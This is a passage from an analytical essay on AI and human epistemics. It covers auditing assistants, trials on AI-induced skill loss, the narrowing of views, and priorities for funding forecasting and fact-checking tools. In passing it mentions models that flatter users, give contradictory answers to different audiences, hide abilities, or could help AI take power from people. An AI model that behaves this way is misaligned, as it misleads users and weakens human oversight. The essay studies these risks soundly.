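Meeting these conditions may make an assistant less popular. Marchal and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to explore the theory that the Earth is flat. As a compromise, they suggest that the assistant add important context by default but leave the user in control. It could explain the theory, as asked, and also why it is wrong.

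### Independent evaluators and rules

Companies have little reason to publish a failed audit, so Finnveden's 2024 essay for Forethought proposes independent evaluators. They would report what share of an assistant's statements are clearly true, debatable or clearly false. They would also run AI lie-detection tests and check whether an assistant changes its tone or sources on topics where its developer might want to mislead people. A published audit like the one above would cover much of the rest of the proposal.

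Finnveden also suggests a law against AI systems that systematically make directly contradictory statements to different audiences. Such a law might cover DeepSeek's answers on abortion, which ranged from nearly total prohibition to broad legality depending on the user. GPT-5.5's answers would be a harder case, because a compromise for conservatives doesn't directly contradict a more liberal answer for liberals. Enforcing the law would require comparing many conversations, so it would depend on evaluators having access.

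A ban on blatant falsehoods could do good if the threshold were high and the judges fair, but it would be riskier because of the political abuse Finnveden warns about. A government that decided what counted as false could punish a company whose assistant repeated accurate criticism of that government. China's rules already go further than such a ban. Timoneda notes that they require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that endangers national unity. The European Union's obligations for general-purpose models cover transparency and systemic risk, not political content.

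Rules that require companies to disclose their policies and allow outside testing are therefore safer than rules about what an assistant may say. They still leave some room for abuse, because whoever chooses the evaluators can influence the results. Using several evaluators with different political ties, as Finnveden suggests for checking AI research, would reduce that risk.

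## Preventing loss of skill and narrowing of views

Even an assistant that gives accurate, even-handed answers could leave its users worse off if they stop reasoning for themselves or all come to think alike. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, treat both as threats to society's ability to form accurate beliefs. The paper's 30 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and several of the people who ran the persuasion experiments described earlier. They set out three main mechanisms:

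- persuasion and manipulation, including harm that nobody intends, such as flattery
- cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to a tool instead of doing it oneself
- feedback loops between people and AI systems, which can narrow the range of ideas that both draw on

Yang and colleagues expect these mechanisms to amplify one another. For example, someone who has lost the habit of checking arguments may be easier to persuade. If many such people repeat the same claim online, AI systems may learn it and pass it on to others. There is some evidence for each mechanism, but the case that they amplify one another rests more on reasoning. Yang and colleagues also think that AI could do more to improve epistemics than any earlier technology, but that this "will not happen by default".

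### Better with the tool, worse without it

Offloading tasks to AI can improve someone's work while making them less able to do it alone. An analyst who asks an AI system to find the weakest step in every argument may write better reports but get worse at finding weak steps. A tester therefore needs to score the analyst's work both with the tool and without it.

Records of how people use assistants don't include the second score. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) points out that these records mostly show people using skills they already have, whereas the experiments mostly study people who are still learning. Good results for skilled workers therefore don't rule out poor results for learners.

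People can also offload beliefs. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) defines this as people leaving an AI system to form and maintain their beliefs, with effects on their behavior and other beliefs. Most experiments so far have tested school subjects and programming, so they are only indirect evidence about belief offloading.

### What randomised trials found

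In the best-known trial, which involved about 1,000 high-school students in Turkey, Bastani and colleagues had some students practise mathematics with an unrestricted GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints, and some without AI. The unrestricted chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but its users then scored 17% lower than the control group on an exam without AI. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did about as well as the control group on the exam.

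*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI also makes people give up sooner. The researchers gave some participants an assistant that already had the answers, then removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, on fractions, the AI group solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

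A flaw in the design may have widened that gap. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the early problems, but people with AI could pass that test without knowing arithmetic. In a second experiment, the researchers used a test taken without AI to decide whom to exclude. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group again solved fewer problems and skipped more.

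Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite effect. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about a subject such as gene editing and write an essay on it, with or without AI. The students who could use AI did better on a test immediately afterwards and were still ahead about a week later.

| Trial | People | What they did with AI | Later result without AI, compared with the control group |
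|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | About 1,000 | Practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot | 17% lower, in the same session |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | Learned an unfamiliar programming library | 17% lower |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 585 | Solved fractions | 71% correct, against 77%, immediately |
| Liu and colleagues, third experiment | 168 | Answered reading questions | 76% correct, against 89%, immediately |
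| Barcaui | 120 | Studied with an unrestricted chatbot | 11 points lower, 45 days later |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | Learned about a new technology | 5.1 points higher, about a week later |

How people used the AI may explain much of the disagreement. In the second fractions experiment, people who had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Contractor and Reyes found that students who used AI to explain concepts kept their gains, but those who had it write text lost the improvement in their essays once they had to write alone.

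These comparisons within the AI groups aren't randomised, because people chose how to use the tool. In the fractions experiment, people in the AI group who reported not using it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group, although neither group had help. The non-users were probably already better at fractions, and people who ask for hints may also differ from people who ask for answers.

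### How strong the case for learning with AI is

Other experiments have also found gains. Contractor and Reyes combined their own estimates with 22 others, from 13 randomised experiments, and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations, a little under twice the typical effect of an educational programme. But many of those experiments tested specially designed tutors, which differ from the chatbots most students use. In Contractor and Reyes's own trial, the students with AI were more likely to cheat on the first test, which could explain up to a third of the immediate gain.

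There is also some evidence from work. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) mentions a field study suggesting that inexperienced employees retained what they had learned with AI. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who had used AI to diagnose a problem did no worse afterwards without it, and less-educated participants did slightly better. The follow-up questions came immediately and concerned the same problem, so the experiment didn't test whether participants would handle a new problem better.

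Reviews of the research also call for caution. According to Futurism's *Lesson Unlearned*, Springer Nature withdrew a much-cited analysis that drew on 51 studies and reported benefits from ChatGPT, because discrepancies undermined confidence in its conclusions.

### What short studies cannot show

A test given minutes after someone loses access to AI can't distinguish a lasting loss from a brief slump. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the effects would last even a few hours, or whether they would grow or fade with daily use. Most of the trials also studied people learning something new, so they can show that AI stopped people from acquiring a skill, but not that experts lose skills they already have.

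A much longer study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students for 30 months and compared those who had started using AI with those who never did. After six months, users' homework scores had risen by 18% and their average time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their scores on monthly exams without AI had fallen by 20%. Scores on the two major entrance exams fell by 18% and 24%. These losses took about two years to appear in full, so a trial that lasts an afternoon could miss most of the effect.

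About 81% of established users finished their homework faster than the quickest students without AI, which suggests that AI was doing it for them. Users who spent as long on homework as other students got similar exam scores. The loss after five months of use also fell from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025, apparently as students or teachers adapted.

Students chose when to start using AI, so something else may have caused part of the decline. For example, a parent who moves away for work might leave a child both more reliant on AI and less able to study. The effect is also unusually large. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* puts it at 1.4 standard deviations, more than four times the gain from a leading trial of AI tutoring in Nigeria. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging scores across subjects makes this figure about twice as large as it would otherwise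 be, but even half of it would be a large loss.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) comes close to a natural experiment that could help confirm the pattern elsewhere. It uses data from a commercial learning platform covering nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. Students spent less time on the kinds of problem that AI could solve. According to Fan's summary, their later scores on those problems fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones.

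The most discussed evidence on the loss of skills people already have comes from colonoscopy. Experienced doctors found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists reasons to doubt this evidence. The study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of the doctors' performance didn't fall significantly. An earlier randomised trial had found no benefit from this kind of AI, which makes it harder to explain the decline as dependence on a useful tool.

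The evidence therefore supports a fairly strong claim about students who let AI do their practice for them and a much weaker one about experts. Fan concludes that no study yet justifies a claim in either direction about whole populations.

### Calculators and search engines

People had similar fears about earlier tools, and research on those tools gives some reason to expect less harm than the alarming studies suggest. People tend to remember less of what they expect to be able to look up again, but they can use the freed effort for something else. Schools adapted to calculators by spending more time on work that machines couldn't do.

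Schools may find that response harder this time. Fan cites an analysis of 574,740 student conversations with an AI assistant, in which students most often handed over creating (39.8%) and analysing (30.2%), the kinds of work schools had previously turned to. Grace Liu accepts that calculators could cause similar declines in unaided performance, but she says in *10 minutes is all it takes* (Live Science, 2026) that AI lets people offload reasoning in many more areas.

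A calculator is also almost never wrong, so someone who has forgotten long division loses little by trusting it. Assistants still make mistakes, and the skills people offload to them may be the ones they need to notice those mistakes.

### How a feedback loop narrows views

AI models learn from people's writing, and people then learn from the models. Some of what people then publish repeats the models' ideas, and developers train later models on that writing. He, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas*, describe AI's three roles in this process as receiving, producing and mediating information. A lot of published text already comes from AI. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of newly published US news articles.

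Suppose 60% of writers on some subject favour one explanation and 40% favour another, and a model always gives the more common one. If a third of new writing copies the model and the rest keeps the existing mix, the more common explanation's share of new writing rises to 73%. If this happens twice more, the share reaches 88% without any new evidence. Real models often mention more than one view, and new evidence can interrupt the process, so this example shows only how the loop could work.

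In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues warn that views can become more alike even when each answer is harmless and helpful, because many people rely on models that developers have tuned in similar ways. Models that flatter users may have the opposite effect, because they repeat each user's own opinion back. Yang and colleagues expect AI to make views more alike overall, but think it could also split people into separate camps.

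### Ten advisers with one source

Relying on one source is dangerous because people then share its errors. Suppose ten advisers each estimate how many homes a flood would reach, and each is typically wrong by 100 homes. If their errors are independent, some guess too high and others too low, so averaging cancels much of the error. If they all got their estimate from the same assistant, they would all be wrong by the same amount in the same direction, and averaging wouldn't reduce the error.

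For *n* advisers with a typical error of *σ*, where the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, the typical error of the average is *σ*√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*). That gives:

| Correlation between advisers' errors | One adviser | Average of 10 | Average of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 100 | 32 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 74 | 71 |
| 1 (identical) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With a correlation of 0.5, ten advisers are worth fewer than two independent ones, and hiring 90 more barely helps.

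A shared source can still be better than independent ones if it is accurate enough. An assistant that was typically wrong by only 25 homes would beat the average of ten independent advisers. But if all ten copied it, they would agree just as closely when it was badly wrong, so no disagreement would prompt anyone to recheck the estimate.

### Whether people's work is becoming more alike

Measurements of similarity give mixed results. Contractor and Reyes used a program to score how similar students' essays were in meaning. Essays by students without AI averaged 0.774, and access to AI changed this by only 0.001. The students answered set questions after reading the same introduction, so their essays may have had little room to become more alike. About a third of those allowed to use AI didn't use it.

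Other studies that Contractor and Reyes cite did find convergence. Customer-support workers using AI began to write more like each other, and people using AI for creative writing or brainstorming produced less varied ideas as a group. Contractor and Reyes suggest that the kind of task matters, because people who ask for ideas may all receive the same popular suggestions, while an essay question leaves room for many valid answers.

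None of these measurements shows that people's beliefs have converged. Two people can use the same phrases but disagree, or reach the same mistaken conclusion in different words. A better test would follow people's opinions and reasons over time, and compare people who use the same assistant with people who use different ones or none.

### Which remedies work

Giving hints instead of answers has the best evidence. In the Turkish trial, it removed any detectable loss of skill, and developers can do it by adding instructions and limits to an existing model. But students given hints did no better on the exam than those who practised without AI. Hints can also be too demanding for beginners. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, those who received direct feedback had about three times the odds of revising their work as those who received only questions to reflect on, and a mixture of the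 two worked best.

A tool can also ask users for their own answer before giving one. A fact-checking assistant might ask whether a photo looks genuine, and why, before showing its verdict. In the closest test that Fan describes, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI system assessed and guided them. Their skills improved by nearly one standard deviation, a very large effect, but the trial didn't isolate the benefit of answering first. Groups have another reason to answer first. If the ten advisers write down their estimates before consulting the assistant, they keep whatever independence they had.

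Showing people disagreement is a more direct remedy for narrow views. In trials described earlier, AI debates improved people's judgments of contested claims, and a bot broadened group discussions. Those trials measured effects immediately, so they don't show whether people became better at finding opposing arguments by themselves.

The remaining option is to keep some settings free of AI, such as the "knowledge sanctuaries" that Marchal and colleagues propose to protect people's resilience. Control groups in several trials show that practice without AI can leave people more capable, but the undergraduates who learned more with AI would have lost out under a general ban. In China, older students lost less than younger ones, which teachers attributed partly to more supervised work and tighter limits on AI. Regular unaided tests seem easier to justify than a ban, since they also reveal a decline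 that good homework would hide.

Liu and colleagues doubt that measures aimed at users will help more than a little while instant answers are so easy to get. They want developers to train assistants to improve what users can later do on their own, as well as to satisfy users now.

### Asking people to explain their work

Institutions can also check understanding directly. For example, a scientific conference could require a video of an author explaining each paper. Researchers could still use AI to find a result, but the conference would expect at least one of them to understand it. This would be a fairly weak check, because an author could rehearse an explanation that AI wrote. Questions the author hasn't seen in advance would be harder to prepare for.

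## Choosing what to build and fund first

A conference that questions authors about their papers is adapting to a problem that AI has already caused. The case for funding AI for epistemics now rests partly on the fear that institutions will often adapt too late. Forethought sets out this case in a 2026 essay. It depends on three premises:

1. People will soon have to make very large decisions about AI.
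2. Better tools could improve the beliefs behind those decisions.
3. Early conditions reinforce themselves, so a good or bad start would have lasting effects.

### Whether large decisions are near

Forethought's examples include how to manage AI systems that don't share their makers' goals, whether to give AI systems rights, and how to divide the resources of space. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that AI might compress a century of progress into a decade. At that rate, a treaty that normally takes five years to negotiate would have to be ready in six months.

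Nobody knows whether events will speed up that much, and some of these decisions may be far off. But AI companies already have to decide whether each new model is safe to release. Dan Schwarz, FutureSearch's chief executive, says in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that OpenAI hired superforecasters to help evaluate the release of GPT-4, and that Google DeepMind later did the same for Gemini. The first premise therefore holds in a modest form. The urgent version depends on rapid change, which would leave people little time to learn from their mistakes.

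### Whether better beliefs would lead to better decisions

Finnveden argues in a 2024 essay for Forethought that most of the risk of AI seizing control comes from "unforced errors". Very few powerful people want AI to seize control, but many may underestimate how likely it is. Finnveden's estimate of the risk would fall by more than half if people had reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it.

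This is a personal judgment, and it assumes that people would act on what they learned. A company might accept that its work is dangerous but continue because it expects its rivals to. To stop, it would need an agreement it could rely on as well as better information. 80,000 Hours therefore groups coordination tools with epistemic tools. Its examples include AI systems that check whether each side is following a treaty. It cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that leaders often choose war over a less damaging settlement because they can't share information or make reliable promises.

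The tools also have to work on the right questions. AI now forecasts events a few months ahead about as well as the best human forecasters, but the decisions on Forethought's list span decades and involve disputed values. There is much less evidence that AI can help with those.

### Whether a good or bad start would last

The third premise is the main reason the work can't wait. Forethought argues that people with good information and sound reasoning can recognise what would improve their reasoning further, while people without them may not. It cites the Scientific Revolution as a case of good epistemics reinforcing themselves, and cults that make members cut off sceptical relatives as a case of bad epistemics doing the same. AI adds new feedback loops, since models learn from text that earlier models wrote, and early assistants shape what users expect and therefore what companies can sell.

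Finnveden's project list for Forethought adds two reasons why timing matters. First, institutions need years to earn a reputation, so one that the public will need in 2030 should start building a track record now. Second, nobody yet knows which side AI-based methods will favour on many controversial questions. Behind this "veil of ignorance", people on both sides might agree to give weight to a method, but once it has contradicted one side, that side has a reason to reject it. Finnveden considers these arguments plausible but less solid than the argument that epistemics matter.

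Forethought concedes that several forces push the other way:

- **Effort.** When public debate is healthy, people stop guarding against what could damage it. Someone who wants to distort it needs willing helpers, and the worse the distortion gets, the more opposition it provokes.
- **Adaptation.** As people get better at spotting lies, liars become subtler. As information gets worse, people lose trust in it and find new ways to check.
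- **Natural limits.** Some things are too complex or random for anyone to predict. At the other extreme, people aren't infinitely suggestible, and reality or news from other countries can correct them.

Forethought replies that AI weakens the first two. Automated labour makes it easier to keep pushing in one direction without helpers, and AI changes people's surroundings faster than they adapt. AI might also make it harder to reach outside sources that would correct false beliefs.

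The evidence so far on adaptation is mixed. In the Chinese study of homework, the damage to exam scores shrank over about two years, and OpenAI withdrew its overly flattering version of GPT-4o. But ordinary flattery has not clearly declined from one generation of models to the next. People seem to correct faults they can see, such as falling exam marks, and to tolerate those they can't see or rather like. The third premise is therefore most convincing for hidden faults and misplaced trust.

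Forethought thinks epistemics could improve or get worse. It suggests that slow adaptation may matter more if they get worse, though it hasn't explored this deeply. It imagines employees who each live in an AI-filtered bubble, which gives their employer a distorted picture even though the employer hasn't adopted any harmful tool. In its hopeful scenario, people routinely check where claims come from. Politicians respond with more evasive language, but the tools for checking claims still help because provenance is hard to fake. A funder can ask whether a tool would still work after dishonest people had adapted to it.

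Both the size of the decisions and the failure to adapt depend on fast AI progress. Someone who expects slow progress can accept that good epistemics matter and still see no need to hurry.

### Three tests for a project

Even if the work is urgent, many projects would make no lasting difference. Finnveden's essay for Forethought offers three questions to ask about a proposal.

**Will more computing power solve the problem anyway?** AI researchers use the phrase "the bitter lesson" for a repeated finding that methods which exploit more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. A forecasting harness with a fixed step for finding a base rate could become unnecessary, because a stronger model will look for one when needed without being told to. But a system that writes and resolves forecasting questions automatically becomes more useful as computing power grows, because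 it can use that power to generate training data.

AI companies already have strong incentives to build agents that can work for longer and to learn how to train models on AI-written data. Both advances will improve AI's epistemic abilities, but a charity has little to add because industry will probably do this work anyway.

**Does it show key decision-makers what is possible?** Finnveden mainly means governments and the leading AI companies, which will be able to do the most once AI is very powerful. A demonstration can succeed by persuading them to invest and prepare, even if its method is obsolete within a year.

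Finnveden has doubts about this last route, because people may judge AI by their general impression of how clever it is, regardless of what a specialised demonstration shows. Human forecasting has also never caught on widely in institutions, though Finnveden expects AI forecasting to do better because people already expect to measure AI with numbers. Finnveden wants projects to be ambitious, since a tool that only found and combined medical trials might work perfectly but do little to improve strategy as a whole.

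Experiments on which AI arguments lead people towards the truth do well on these tests, and there is another reason to start them early. Backtests don't work on people, who remember what happened, so a study of how people forecast with AI help has to wait for the events they are forecasting, and more computing power won't shorten that wait.

### Understanding ahead of building

Finnveden suspects, but isn't confident, that it would be good for AI to get good at understanding the world before it gets very good at building new technology. New technologies can cause accidents or help people make weapons, and better forecasts and policy analysis could reduce those dangers. The order is also a reason not to leave hard questions for future AI to solve, because the AI abilities that cause a problem may arrive before those that could help with it.

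80,000 Hours calls this approach "differential technology development", which means influencing the order in which technologies arrive. A charity can speed up a helpful tool without anyone's permission, whereas slowing down a dangerous one usually requires companies or governments to agree.

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that even small speed-ups could matter, because a tool might then arrive before the dangerous capability it helps manage. Suppose the capability will arrive in month 24 and the tool in month 27. Finishing the tool four months sooner would put it first. If the tool were due in month 40, the same effort would only shorten the dangerous period from 16 months to 12. If it were due in month 20, it would come first anyway. The argument is strongest when the two dates are close, but funders rarely know either date.

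Work on understanding could also backfire. 80,000 Hours says that an AI system that forecasts well may also plan well, and that skilled planning could help AI take power from people. It considers fact-checking tools much safer to build. In the list for Forethought, Finnveden makes a related distinction between making models more capable and getting better at using the abilities they already have. Finnveden prefers the second, because a hostile model could use its hidden abilities whether or not its developers knew how to. Debate and other oversight methods mostly make better use of existing abilities.

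### How much time a harness buys

General-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasters, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026). In July, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, estimated the gap at 9 to 12 months, and Metaculus estimates that a good harness, the software built around a model, is worth nine months. These estimates are rough, so they don't establish that the gap is shrinking.

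Suppose a better harness is worth six months of model progress and takes four months to build. If the team launches it with the model it started with, general models will have advanced four months in the meantime, leaving users a lead of only two. Switching to the newest model at launch gives users the full six months, provided the harness helps that model just as much. To keep the lead, the team has to switch again with every new model. Keeping it gets harder as companies build the useful steps into their own products, and Alexander expects them to copy the start-ups' methods.

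A funder who pays for a harness therefore gets a given level of forecasting about six months early. Forethought thinks this can be worthwhile if those months are critical, or if the harness produces data that helps later systems. For example, a government that has to decide on an AI treaty this spring can't wait until autumn for a better forecast. The money would probably do more elsewhere if people could wait a little longer for the same benefit.

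Data with recorded dates may stay useful for longer. FutureSearch keeps snapshots of the internet so that it can test a new model on events the model hasn't seen. Schwarz told The Transcript Desk that the company could evaluate Claude Fable within 24 hours of its release. A developer who relied on four-month contests would get only three results a year. Hindustan Times reports that start-ups also look for an advantage in data others lack, such as the paywalled datasets that Mantic gives its AI.

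But snapshots go out of date too. One from 2025 is little use for testing a model trained on text from 2026, because that text may include what happened next. Someone has to keep collecting snapshots, and a missed month is hard to recreate because websites edit their old pages. It is therefore better to fund an ongoing archive than a single dataset.

In the essay for Forethought, Finnveden makes the more ambitious proposal of training models on text in date order. Copies saved at different stages would contain no information about later events, which is what tests of long-range forecasting require. A company would have to commit to this before an expensive training run, and it won't do so until smaller trials show that the order doesn't weaken the model. Developers may also want to use the same text more than once, which would disrupt the sequence. The dates needn't be perfect, since labelling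 an old document as new only withholds a little information from the early copies. Labelling a new document as old is more serious, because it could reveal the outcome a copy is asked to forecast.

### When AI does most of the development

Forethought expects AI to take over more programming, experiment design and product design, so that anyone with a large enough computing budget could build strong tools quickly. The remaining limits would be the size of that budget, whether the right people trust and use the tools, and whether anyone can tell if the tools' answers are true.

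The 2026 Metaculus Cup partly supports this, since one person with a small budget beat well-funded start-ups. Development effort already seems to matter less than it did, but a large budget isn't yet decisive.

If Forethought is right, a small organisation should spend less of its time on code that AI will soon write and more on work that happens at human speed. It could collect people's judgments of what wise decisions look like, or record researchers' discussions so that a later system can learn how they reason. It could also persuade AI companies, governments and large philanthropies to set aside computing power for epistemic tools. Forethought hopes someone will find a form of self-play for reasoning, in which a system improves by practising against itself, as game-playing programs do. The rules of a game decide who won, but nobody has found an equally reliable way to judge arguments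 about philosophy.

### Trust lock-in

Trust and adoption reinforce each other, because people use tools they trust and come to trust tools that many others use. This is usually harmless. It becomes trust lock-in when the early winner doesn't deserve its position but is too well established to replace. Forethought thinks this is most likely to happen with a mediocre tool whose developer has commercial reasons to make it praise itself and disparage its rivals. A chatbot could do this especially easily if people asked it which chatbot to trust.

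Forethought argues that cautious people shouldn't wait until their tools are excellent, because the first tool will have an advantage, and if they stay out, that tool will belong to someone less careful. This argument is persuasive when a rival is about to launch anyway. But a well-meaning group can also create a mediocre standard that outlasts its usefulness. It can reduce that risk by publishing its data in a form that a better tool could use.

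The list for Forethought suggests two institutions that could earn trust before controversial answers are published. One would use AI to investigate many subjects and publish its reasoning in full, as the charity evaluator GiveWell does. The other would be a government agency modelled on the US Congressional Budget Office, which Congress set up in the 1970s to reduce its reliance on figures from the president's budget office.

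### Capture and unequal access

A powerful group could also take control of a tool. Forethought points to a long history of attempts to influence what people believe, including state propaganda and lobbying by the sugar and tobacco industries. If most people learn about the world through a few AI systems, changing those systems would be easier than influencing thousands of newspapers and teachers. Users noticed the unauthorised change that made Grok bring up South Africa unprompted, but they might miss a subtler one.

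People can do harm without intending it. A company might train its assistant partly to increase profits without considering how that would bias the answers. Others might do harm deliberately, for example by burying an important fact under many readable but irrelevant reports, or by using AI surveillance to punish people for what they seem to think.

Access to the best tools may also be unequal. Whoever has them could turn better information into money or political power, then use that to stay ahead. Finnveden thinks it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get powerful tools at about the same time, so that they can check each other. One reader who replied to Forethought expects that the best AI will always cost far more than the free versions most people use. Access to forecasting has so far become more equal because AI has made it much cheaper. The best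 systems could still become exclusive if accuracy comes to depend on how much computing power a customer can buy.

Forethought mainly recommends supporting systems that outsiders can audit, so that people who disagree about whom to trust can inspect a record of how the systems work and behave. It also prefers builders who don't profit from attention or political influence. These organisations rarely have the largest budgets, so as a compromise they could evaluate other people's tools, which costs less than building their own.

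Auditing helps most against hidden manipulation and less against an incumbent whose faults everyone knows. The code and data behind X's own note writer are public, yet it still produces about half of the notes that X displays. People also need computing power to run an open tool, so a funder who cares about equal access may have to pay for that separately.

### Three kinds of work compared

Forethought compares forecasting, tracking misinformation and automating conceptual research, such as philosophy. Together with Finnveden's tests, the comparison suggests the following:

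| | Forecasting | Misinformation tracking | Conceptual research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone check the answers? | Yes, within months for short-range questions | Often, though people dispute the sources | Rarely |
| Will more computing power solve it? | Much of it | It makes tools cheaper, but not more trusted | Only if someone finds a sound way to score ideas |
| Will industry do it anyway? | Yes, where it pays | Platforms will, on their own terms | Probably not soon |
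| Can it win over decision-makers? | Yes, with a track record | Only if opposed groups trust it | Perhaps too easily |
| Main danger | Unequal access | Trust lock-in | Epistemic misalignment |
| Best early spending | Dated data and harder tests | Open tools and outside audits | Research on how to train and judge such tools |

Forecasting is the easiest of the three to improve and needs a charity's help the least. Users can also spot bad forecasting tools by their track records. People might eventually trust forecasts so much that the forecasts change what happens, as when a prediction that a bank will fail makes its customers withdraw their money. Forethought thinks this problem is a long way off.

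Automation could make misinformation tracking harder to do responsibly. A good tracker currently needs editorial judgment and subject knowledge, which Forethought thinks responsible organisations are more likely to have. If computing power can replace these, anyone with money can build a tracker that looks just as authoritative. This is a good reason to get open versions into use early.

Of the areas that companies will neglect, conceptual research most deserves attention, but it also gives the weakest feedback on whether an AI tool works. People might adopt a tool because they find its answers satisfying, long before anyone can tell whether those answers are right. Funders should therefore pay for ways to evaluate these tools before they pay to distribute them.

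On this evidence, a funder with a few million dollars should probably leave short-range forecasting to companies. The money would do more good if spent on archives of timestamped data, tests of conditional and long-range forecasts, and independent audits of the assistants and fact-checkers that people already use. All of these would remain useful after newer models are released.

### Objections to the field as a whole

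Some people think the market will supply these tools without help. It largely has in forecasting, where several start-ups compete for customers and, Schwarz says, the leading AI companies now focus a lot of attention. 80,000 Hours partly agrees, but says companies have much less reason to build tools for ethical reasoning or to forecast events that nobody trades on. It adds that waiting could mean getting good tools only after the most dangerous decisions. Its example of a harmful delay is the COVID-19 vaccine, which arrived about 15 years after researchers had proved the underlying mRNA technology. That example is weaker than it looks, because COVID-19 didn't exist for most of those years.

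Others worry that the same tools will help people who want to deceive or dominate. This risk varies by tool, so it makes more sense to judge each one separately. A tool that traces claims to their sources gives a liar little help, while a persuasive chatbot helps whoever writes its instructions and a forecaster helps anyone with a plan. 80,000 Hours expects the benefits to be larger than the harms overall, because it thinks few people are truly malicious and most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or a failure to cooperate. But a few well-funded manipulators can affect millions of people, and in the persuasion experiments, AI spread false beliefs about as well as it corrected them.

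A deeper objection is that people lack the motivation to find the truth, and more information won't supply it. Another reader replying to Forethought suggests this may be most of the problem. When people feel threatened, they tend to say and believe what strengthens their ties to allies. A manipulator can encourage this by adding so much noise that people correctly conclude they can't tell what is true, and stop trying. Alexander is also pessimistic, having watched technically skilled people post claims that a brief conversation with an AI would have refuted. Even willing decision-makers may not know what to do with a probability. De Neufville thinks using forecasts may now be harder than producing them.

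This objection is partly right. The people in the debunking trials were paid to take part, and most of the public will never open a fact-checking program. But many people ask Grok whether a post is true, and Community Notes reach readers who never asked for a correction. The objection is therefore stronger against tools that people have to seek out than against tools that appear where people already are, or that make speakers more careful because others can check what they say.

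Other work on AI safety might matter more than AI for epistemics. In 2025, Forethought argued that about 30% of people working to prevent existential catastrophes (which would destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future) should focus on speeding up helpful AI applications, and that the share might later exceed half. 80,000 Hours ranks AI for decision-making below its top priorities and would like a few hundred people to work on it. It warns that the field is immature, with few jobs, and that some projects will achieve nothing or do harm.

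The two positions are closer than they look, because Forethought's 30% also covers automated safety research, information security and protection against pandemics. Neither organisation offers a calculation to support its figure. The smaller figure seems easier to defend for epistemics alone, since hardly anyone has yet shown that these tools improve an important decision.

### Advisers that might counsel restraint

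Some writers on AI safety hope that good epistemics could directly prevent the outcome they fear most, an intelligence explosion in which AI systems build better AI systems so quickly that people lose control. If governments and companies relied on AI advisers that reasoned well, and such an explosion really was dangerous, the advisers should recognize the danger and recommend slowing down. Rival companies might find it easier to agree on a pause if all their advisers independently recommended one. AI systems might also have their own reason to be cautious, because a model that helps build its successor is helping to replace itself.

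AI advisers on strategy might not make AI development safer. Developers could train a model not to raise concerns about their own business. A flattering adviser would tell a chief executive who wanted to press ahead that the risks were manageable. Different groups might also use different advisers, so that the cautious groups slowed down while the others didn't. Many people already believe that AI development is moving too fast and have been unable to stop it, which suggests that a lack of advice isn't the main problem. And if the advisers had bad goals, teaching them strategy would make them more dangerous.

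Good advisers might also disappoint people who favour restraint. Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centres. Their estimates were 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, who belongs to a movement that is spending a lot of money to achieve such a treaty, decided these systems were probably not good at this kind of question. That could be correct, since forecasters have repeatedly misjudged AI, but people also tend to dismiss a method once it has contradicted them. A low probability doesn't mean the treaty is a bad idea. The movement would learn more by asking which actions would raise the probability, and by how much.

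Nobody seems to have tested whether AI advisers would recommend restraint. Researchers could start by asking leading models from several companies whether their own developer should slow down, then whether a rival should, while varying who appears to be asking. If a model's advice changed with the company or the user, nobody should rely on it when deciding whether to slow down.
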